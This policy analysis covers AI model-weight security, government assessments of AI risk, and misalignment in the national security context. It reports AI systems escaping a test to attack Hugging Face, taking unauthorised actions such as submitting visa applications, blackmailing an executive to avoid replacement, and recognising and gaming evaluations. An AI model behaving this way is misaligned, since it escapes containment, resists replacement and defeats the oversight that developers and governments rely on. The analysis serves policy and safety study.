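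*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual yardstick for security against model theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should usually stop.

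| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication; standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; reviews by outside testers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for anyone who works with the weights; a program to detect insider threats |
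| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret material; eight independent layers |

On model theft, the government contributed knowledge of attackers. Six of the people RAND interviewed were government security specialists, and many national security experts told RAND that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public. A company that planned its defenses from published cases would therefore underestimate what those states can do. RAND identified eight attack methods that are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states, and suggested that many companies may not have considered them.

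The levels are still rough. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach at the time and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

One obstacle is that companies sell their models over the internet. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that attackers can't extract its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for level 5, written with advice from lab security staff and former officials. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, working for years with up to $1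 billion. It would keep the weights in sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying a four-terabyte model would take about 15 months.

They are less sure how to vet the staff. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't look the applicant up in an intelligence agency's files on foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues say labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or even new laws to vet staff well enough. According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China by some measures, and a government clearance process might exclude many of them, including people who work on safety. Nevo answers that only small groups need to work under level 5 rules, since most lab staff never need to read a leading model's weights directly.

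The leading labs are far from level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them at roughly level 3 in mid-2026. On December 4 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same report as placing them below level 3. Either way, more than two years after RAND published its levels, the companies could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

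The labs have started to hire from US intelligence (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). These hires bring a former officer's experience, but the labs still depend on warnings from the agencies for current intelligence. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Each American company sees only the queries sent to its own models, so agencies that hear from all of them can spot a campaign that one company might miss.

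Securing a model's weights does not stop distillation, because copying a model this way requires only its answers to questions. It also does not protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can give away an important insight in a short conversation. The government has mostly let companies decide how much security to buy, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in mid-2026 that it would compel them to do more.

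### Which of these measures would help against misalignment?

Secure containment would help a good deal. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). No foreign state or thief was involved. If the test had run on a network with no outside connections, the models would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face.

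Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. They say the defenses overlap substantially with those against foreign states. Physical limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for every critical operation work the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to move the weights.

But their draft doesn't yet include any measures designed for misaligned models, and some of its measures, such as interviewing references, don't apply to models. More importantly, labs increasingly want models to do research inside the secure network, where a model could quietly spoil a safety experiment without ever leaving the network. Containment also ends when a company releases the model to customers.

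*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs first secure the models they use internally, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. These models would be especially dangerous if stolen, and some might be dangerous even if no one steals them. A lab worried only about China might instead start with its most commercially valuable model.

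Government misuse testing is only partly useful for finding misalignment. CAISI and AISI now have skilled staff and access to unreleased models, and their simulated attacks show how much damage a model could do by itself as well as what a criminal could do with it. But a misuse test measures what a model can do when someone pushes it. To find misalignment, testers have to learn what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Removing the safeguards improves misuse tests, but testers are then studying a version that most customers will never use and that may behave differently from the released one.

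Project Glasswing helps indirectly, because once a flaw is fixed, neither criminals nor an escaped model can exploit it. The nuclear classifier would help very little. It detects people asking about weapons, and a model pursuing its own aims might never have such a conversation.

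## Can security thinking built around adversaries deal with misaligned AI?

Security analysts usually judge a threat by an opponent's capability, or what it could do, and its intent, or whether it wants to do it. A threat needs both, so some analysts score the two and multiply them. France could destroy London with nuclear weapons, but Britain doesn't prepare for this because France doesn't want to. A lone fanatic may want to destroy London but lack the means.

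| | A foreign service steals a model | A terrorist uses a model to make a virus | A model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can its hackers get past the company's defenses, and does it have the chips to run the model? | How far could this person get alone, and how much does the model add? | What could the model do with the access its developer gives it? |
| Evidence of capability | Earlier break-ins; the size of its staff and budget | Training; purchases; laboratory trials with beginners | Tests of the model |
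| Intent | Does its government want American models? | Does this person want to kill? | What objectives did the model pick up in training? |
| Evidence of intent | Intercepted orders; defectors; earlier thefts | Messages; associates; earlier crimes | Its behavior in tests and its written reasoning, both of which may mislead |
| Ways to lower the threat | Better defenses; sanctions; expelling spies | Safeguards on the model; screening of DNA orders; arrest | Retraining; less access; not using the model |

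Suppose an analyst makes a crude estimate of threat by scoring capability and intent from 0 to 5 and multiplying the two (the scores here are made up). The terrorist gets 5 for intent but only 1 for capability when working alone, so the threat is 5. If a model raised the capability to 3, the threat would be 15. Officials can't do much about the terrorist's intent, so they should keep the capability at 1. The foreign service might get 5 for intent and 4 for capability, and the company can lower the capability score by improving its security.

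Suppose testers give a misaligned model a capability score of 4. The model has no enemy behind it, so an analyst might enter 0 for intent. The threat score would then be 0, however capable the model is.

A more careful analyst would try to estimate the model's objectives, but the usual evidence is missing. Nobody gave the model orders that a spy could intercept. If the model is new, it may have no track record. Good behavior in a test could mean that the model is well aligned or that it recognized the test.

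Deterrence is also doubtful, since nobody knows which threats would change a model's behavior. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, leading models facing replacement regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent it. The scenarios were contrived, but the results suggest that a threat could provoke the behavior it was meant to stop.

Analysts who can't read an opponent's intent traditionally plan against its capabilities alone. This is a sensible way to design safeguards for AI, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether to use a model, because the official wants the model to be capable.

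### Insiders and accidents

Security agencies also have a method for dealing with employees who pass every background check and then betray them. Insider-threat programs limit each employee's access and log their activity, which works even when no one knows who the traitor is.

The draft standard for level 5 security and CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) both treat a misaligned model as an insider threat. Models now write training code, generate training data and help evaluate their successors, which gives them access much like an insider's. *Off Target* recommends exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model, which can be run without first proving that the real model is misaligned. The team gets whatever access the model would have, such as email and code repositories, and tries to do harm without setting off the safeguards.

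The comparison with human insiders has limits. Investigators look for debts, grudges and foreign contacts, and a model has none of these. Two copies of one model are also less independent of each other than two human guards, because the copies share any flaw from training. CNAS therefore suggests that agencies using AI in sensitive work buy from at least two developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

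Accident safety starts from the opposite assumption, that nobody meant any harm. Patriot missile batteries, for example, have failed without any sabotage. In 1991 a timing error in one battery's software kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The military responded to such accidents by investing in testing for decades, which worked reasonably well because engineers can trace the rules in conventional software.

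They can't do that with a neural network, whose behavior comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers. Unlike a missile battery, a neural network may also behave differently because someone is testing it. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

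An agency dealing with misalignment would need an insider-threat specialist's suspicion and an accident investigator's willingness to look for causes other than an enemy. The national security community already employs both, though usually in different offices.

### What national security practitioners think

The best evidence of how the national security community sees misalignment is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. The institute invited 350 people and received 111 completed responses between April 30 and July 15. Of these respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

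The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. The researchers recruited respondents, all based in the United States, through professional networks and referrals from other respondents, and offered each $150. They acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue, so the results are a poor guide to what the average Pentagon official thinks.

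72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats from AI to US national security. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI, with 39% each.

That ranking fits the idea that security professionals think first of enemies, but other answers fit it less well. Respondents' top concern about military AI in particular was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control. Nuclear specialists worried most about accidental use of nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

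The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary describes this last result as 33% of respondents expecting the scenario, but in the full report, 33% is the median estimate of its probability. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

It is hard to know what respondents pictured. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Many must therefore either think that AI could escape human control without mass deaths, or have had in mind something milder, such as a program nobody can switch off for a week.

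Of the 56 people in the survey who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit. Another nine put both in the same range, so they may or may not think the risk is too high. Together, these groups make up 34 of the 111 respondents, but the report's foreword describes them as a majority of the whole sample.

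In written answers, a smaller group said misalignment and loss of control were underrated, and several respondents noted that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign. Respondents split 39% to 39% on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack that turned out to come from OpenAI's escaped models. The answers suggest that practitioners can recognize a danger that involves no adversary, but that their institutions give them few ways to act on it.

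### Speed or alignment at the Pentagon

*Off Target* was an attempt to change that. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it, so both this paper and the survey used safety advocates' money to introduce the problem of misalignment to a defense audience.

The paper distinguishes misalignment from sabotage, which involves an enemy, and from ordinary unreliability. A more capable model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a more capable version will find more of them. The fault can also stay hidden during development. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, and no test on the original courses would have shown this. Finally, a misaligned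 system's errors push in a consistent direction, so they can add up instead of canceling out.

CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment may be likelier in military settings:

- War produces situations unlike anything in training, and an enemy creates such situations on purpose.
- Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require secrecy, deception and force. A model has to learn to deceive when authorized without learning to deceive in general.
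- Training data contains many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that models pick up behavior from such stories.

These are plausible arguments more than findings. The paper notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models misbehave. It also observed in March that misalignment had been worse in experiments than in real use. That became less reassuring over the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all published reports on security incidents.

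The paper also warns buyers against rejecting every model that writes that it intends to deceive. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes includes such statements. Rejecting these models would be understandable, but developers could respond by training models not to write such things down, which would hide the intention without removing it.

The paper's main opponent is official policy. In an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out to put AI into use faster throughout the armed forces. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo has four provisions that bear on testing:

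- The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a condition that later figured in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

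Hegseth doesn't define alignment in the memo, so it isn't clear what he meant by it. According to CNAS, the department's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values, which is broader than whether a model pursues the objectives its users intended. Hegseth also complains about "ideological 'tuning'", so he may have been thinking partly of politics.

On the ordinary reading, though, the memo compares two risks, and the first, moving too slowly, is real. A military that tests software for two years will always fight with old software. Much of the memo is about giving the department's three million personnel tools like chatbots that help with paperwork, which don't need the same checks as a targeting system.

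CNAS calls the urgency of recent policy appropriate but disagrees with Hegseth about what happens when a flawed system goes into use. Hegseth expects failure to speed up learning, as it does with ordinary software, where users find a bug and engineers fix it. That works when the fault appears early and does limited damage. If a model behaves well until conditions change, nobody can learn from its fault before then, and if it copies itself to outside computers, its operators may be unable to correct it. Thirty days is probably enough to find out whether a model is useful but is unlikely to be enough to find a fault that training has hidden.

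Congress has limited the damage a little. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive either requirement. But the department could meet both while testing models only for accuracy and cybersecurity, not for misalignment.

### Did renaming the institutes push misalignment aside?

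Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. If the security framing leads governments to neglect misalignment, that neglect should be visible in the work these bodies do.

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work and gained a team on criminal misuse. AI Now criticized its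 new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn toward military uses of AI.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that every harm on the new list had a clear perpetrator. It compared this focus to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe.

However, in a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also insisted that its work "won't change" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

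Officials have an incentive to say such things, so the AI Security Institute's later work is better evidence. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The institute's website still says its goal is to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and features a study of how AI models persuade people alongside its work on cyberattacks.

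The government has also kept funding it, announcing another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with recruiting leading technical staff into government for less than companies pay. The renaming shifted its focus away from social harms, but not from misalignment.

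Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. This weakness is larger than any that comes from its name. A company might gladly let the institute test a model for cyber risks but refuse to reveal how it trained the model, which investigators may need to know to find misalignment.

The American institute has fared worse. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as the industry's main government contact for testing and research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists tasks that included developing tests with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but also guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of AI standards. FedScoop judged at the time that the institute's main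 role was largely unchanged.

In the fall of 2026 the administration renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center that November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April had lost the job within days, the next had resigned after a few months, and the center still had no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

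The center's budget was also small before the renaming. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million in both 2024 and 2025. The think tank IFP says a federal loan raised the total to about $15 million in fiscal 2026, and estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year.

The center's publications changed more. It had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, after reports that the administration had told it to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let it keep publishing. He argued on national security grounds that public evaluations help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

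Some of the center's work has still come out. NIST has since released its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, along with a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps its users. In October, Scale AI published a test it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The chemistry test is about misuse, while the guidance on incidents may be partly a response to models escaping from tests.

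The administration's wish to promote the industry and control what the center publishes explains at least as much of this as the security framing does. The center's 2025 name contains "standards" and "innovation" but not "security", and Lutnick promised not to regulate. NIST's consortium of outside AI experts also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, and The National (2026) reports that its new focus is innovation and adoption. Britain adopted the security label more openly than the United States did, yet kept more of its alignment work.

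Security thinking has had a clearer effect on what the US government measures. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capability of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Neither this process nor the misuse tests that CAISI already runs are designed to find misalignment. In March, CNAS recommended that CAISI add alignment to its work, including tests for strategic deception and covert communication between models. Eight months later, CAISI had no permanent director to act on the recommendation.

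## What have government-commissioned security assessments said about losing control of AI?

Since 2018 the US government has ordered several studies of AI and national security. They differ widely in how much they discuss loss of control, and the study that treated it most seriously has had no visible effect on policy.

### Competition and arms control

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 and asked it how the United States could advance AI to meet its defense needs. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Jason Matheny, who was then running CSET. After two years of hearings, briefings and staff research, the commission published a final report of more than 750 pages in March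 2021.

The commissioners wrote at length about testing military AI and about "justified confidence", meaning good grounds for trusting a system to do what its commanders expect. In a short passage, they advised the government to watch for advances toward AI more general than anything that existed in 2021, and to keep such systems aligned with American goals and values. Most of their detailed proposals were about research funding, recruitment, chips and competition with China. Congress wrote many of these into later defense acts, and the commission's call for tighter controls on chipmaking machines anticipated the rules of October 2022.

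The State Department asked a narrower question of its International Security Advisory Board, a standing panel of outside experts, which reported in October 2023 on what AI means for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. That question covers matters such as whether AI could help inspectors find hidden weapons sites, but it doesn't naturally extend to a company losing control of its own model. The department's diplomats, whom the board was advising, had taken their best-known step on military AI eight months before the report, with a political declaration asking governments, among other things, to be able to shut down military systems that behave in unintended ways.

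### Gladstone's action plan

In February 2024 the same department received a very different document. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, had been briefing American officials on AI risk since 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* recounts that officials agreed the risks were significant but kept telling them that another team was responsible. In late 2021 they found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies.

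In October 2022, after more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The brothers' four-person company, Gladstone AI, won the $250,000 contract. Their co-author was Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had been running the company.

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading labs. They distinguished weaponization, in which somebody uses AI to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack or to control swarms of robots, from loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that nobody can contain it. They argued that advanced systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and might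 "behave adversarially to human beings by default".

They thought that competition between labs made both dangers worse, since a company that expects to win most of the market by building AGI first has little reason to spend time on safety. They also thought that both grew as the technology spread. Their plan therefore tries to slow development and limit who can do it, in this order:

1. Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the chip supply chain.
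2. The government would use the time gained to train officials, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans, and pay for safety standards and alignment research.
3. Over four years or more, Congress would create an agency to license the development and use of advanced AI, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.
4. The United States would extend the system abroad through international law, an agency to check compliance, and a supply chain agreement with allies.

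The most drastic proposal was a legal cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. According to TIME, Gladstone suggested that the new agency might set the cap just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed, then raise or lower it depending on how safe the latest models proved. Companies would need permission to train models above a lower threshold. The government would also urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

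To weigh the drawbacks of such rules, Harris and colleagues borrowed the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. They defined AI breakout time as how long somebody would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. Their sample rules were meant to keep the breakout time for a GPT-4 equivalent at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

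The nonproliferation bureau would have understood this measure easily, but it works much better for weaponization than for loss of control. It shows how long a terrorist group or a rival state would take to catch up, but not whether the leading company can control its own model. The cap on training addresses loss of control more directly, because it would also stop a licensed American lab from building a model too capable to contain.

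### How good was Gladstone's evidence?

The plan relies heavily on interviews with people in the labs. This was a sensible way to learn about companies that publish little about their own security, and many interviewees would probably have refused to speak under their own names. But readers can't check anonymous accounts or tell whether the people who agreed to talk were unusually worried. Gladstone also reported that some lab employees had privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, though it acknowledged that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

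The published sources are also limited. Of the fourteen references in the plan's summary, two are to Gladstone's own earlier work for the same project, and eleven are news articles, company statements, congressional testimony and a tweet. The only technical paper, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, proves that in many simplified environments the best strategy is to keep one's options open. That result is about ideal decision-makers, and researchers would need further evidence to show that a model trained by a company behaves the same way.

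Harris and colleagues argued that because the danger was severe, uncertain and irreversible, the government should leave a wide margin of safety and use several overlapping controls in case any one of them failed. Engineers design dams in much the same way, but they can use flood records to decide how wide the margin should be. Harris and colleagues didn't claim to know how large the danger was, and without some estimate of it, their argument could justify a cap at GPT-4's level or at a hundredth of that level. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 supports Gladstone's claim that the labs' containment was weak, but it doesn't show that such systems are uncontrollable by default.

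Gladstone also had a financial interest in some of its advice, since it earned its money by briefing officials on AI and recommended that the government spend heavily on educating them about it. Beall left the company to start a political action committee for AI safety legislation, which launched on the day the report came out. The State Department had paid a company with strong prior views to assess a danger that the company had brought to the department's attention, though none of this makes the report wrong.

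Headlines about the government-commissioned report made it sound more official than it was. Its first page states that the views in it "do not reflect" those of the department or the US government. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the cap without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on open models would simply send their developers to Europe.

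The department didn't answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether the bureau had added AI to its list. In securitization theory's terms, Gladstone made a securitizing move and its audience never publicly replied. Official interest soon shifted toward building advanced AI. In November 2024 the US–China commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like program to build AGI, and Gladstone's 2025 report examined how to secure a national superintelligence project.

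### RAND and the intelligence agencies

Congress had already asked about AI accidents in a little-noticed law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which passed as part of a defense bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back civilization worldwide or cause human extinction. It listed nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

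The department gave the work to a research center that RAND runs for it. In October 2024 RAND published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which reviews existing research on six hazards, including AI. The report treats AI partly as something that makes other hazards worse, for instance by helping people make pathogens. It also considers whether AI could disrupt economies and infrastructure, or leave people disempowered. Disempowerment is close to loss of control, although it can happen gradually as well as through an AI's sudden escape.

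RAND recommended more federal research, more discussion with other countries, and planning for uncertainty that no research will remove. It did not propose a cap on training or a licensing agency. The report came out days before the 2024 presidential election and led to no AI regulation.

US intelligence agencies write a threat assessment for Congress every year. In the 2024 edition, they warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. The 2025 edition begins with drug cartels and terrorists, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discusses AI mainly as something that adversaries, above all China, use or want. The agencies expect China to try to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

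A report organized around adversaries has no obvious place for an American model that misbehaves on its own. These assessments also customarily leave policy recommendations to others, so they would not have proposed controls even if they had covered this danger.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up its own committee to think about AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025), and Congress adopted a version of it under the vaguer name of Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

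AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the committee's six duties. Two concern only adversaries, covering what they might do with AI, including AGI, and how to defend against it. The other four cover the department's own policy, forecasts of the technology, effects on military operations, and a strategy for adoption and oversight. The text never mentions misalignment, but it calls for the committee to consider whether people can override AI, and for guardrails that keep appropriate human decision making "to the extent practical". Officials could study loss of control under several of these duties, but the law doesn't require them to.

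Members of Congress have some influence over which of these happens. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, who later got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defense bill, wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the committee's work. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine Chinese security practices, and study what sabotage of leading models might involve.

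The committee may have little effect. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no staff or money of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. By June 30, 2026, nearly three months after the deadline for setting it up, they had found no public sign that it existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

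### Does the Super Intelligence Force cover misbehaving AI?

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the first of these bodies led by an intelligence chief, although its chairman, Jay Clayton, isn't a career intelligence officer. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and became director of national intelligence only in July 2026. The three vice chairs are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Hegseth among the other members, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as an outside adviser.

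The charter directs the group to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" (SI stands for super intelligence) while preventing overregulation that would stifle innovation and competition. That phrase clearly covers a terrorist using a chatbot, and it could also cover a model that escapes from a test, though the wording leaves this unclear.

The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. At that meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area should include misaligned systems, unless the advisers take it to be about companies' paperwork.

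The task force's first case also involved no foreign enemy. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders responded by warning AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This resembles how governments handle aviation accidents, where an airline has to report a near miss whether or not anybody meant harm.

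The remit therefore covers misbehaving AI, but the task force has few means of dealing with it. Stan says its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force as relying on current law. Clayton has rejected a coordinated slowdown, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September to give companies more time to evaluate new models. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

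Companies may also hesitate to report to Michael because the Pentagon buys their models and, in its dispute with Anthropic, showed that it was willing to punish a supplier. A lab might reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon would bring up an honest account of a misbehaving model in a later contract negotiation.

In early December the task force agreed on a schedule for safety measures with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The measures are voluntary, and the auditors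 have no deadline for finishing their work.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let AI companies form a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He thinks the companies would measure, among other things, how controllable and aligned their systems are. He expects the national security community to care more about whether a model can produce classified insights. If he is right, the companies would do most of the work on misalignment, and the government would concentrate on adversaries.

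### Mandate, authors or date?

| Assessment | Ordered by | Written by | Method | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Congress | 15 commissioners, many from technology companies | Hearings, briefings, staff research | A short passage in more than 750 pages |
| International Security Advisory Board, 2023 | State Department | Outside experts | Panel study | Not part of the assigned question |
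| *Defense in Depth*, 2024 | State Department's nonproliferation bureau | Gladstone AI | More than 200 conversations | One of the two main dangers |
| *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024 | Congress, through Homeland Security | RAND | Review of research | Part of one hazard among six |
| Annual threat assessments, 2024 and 2025 | Congress | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence analysis | Little or none |
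| AI Futures Steering Committee, due January 2027 | Congress | Senior Pentagon officials | Meetings at least every three months | Implied by a duty on human override |
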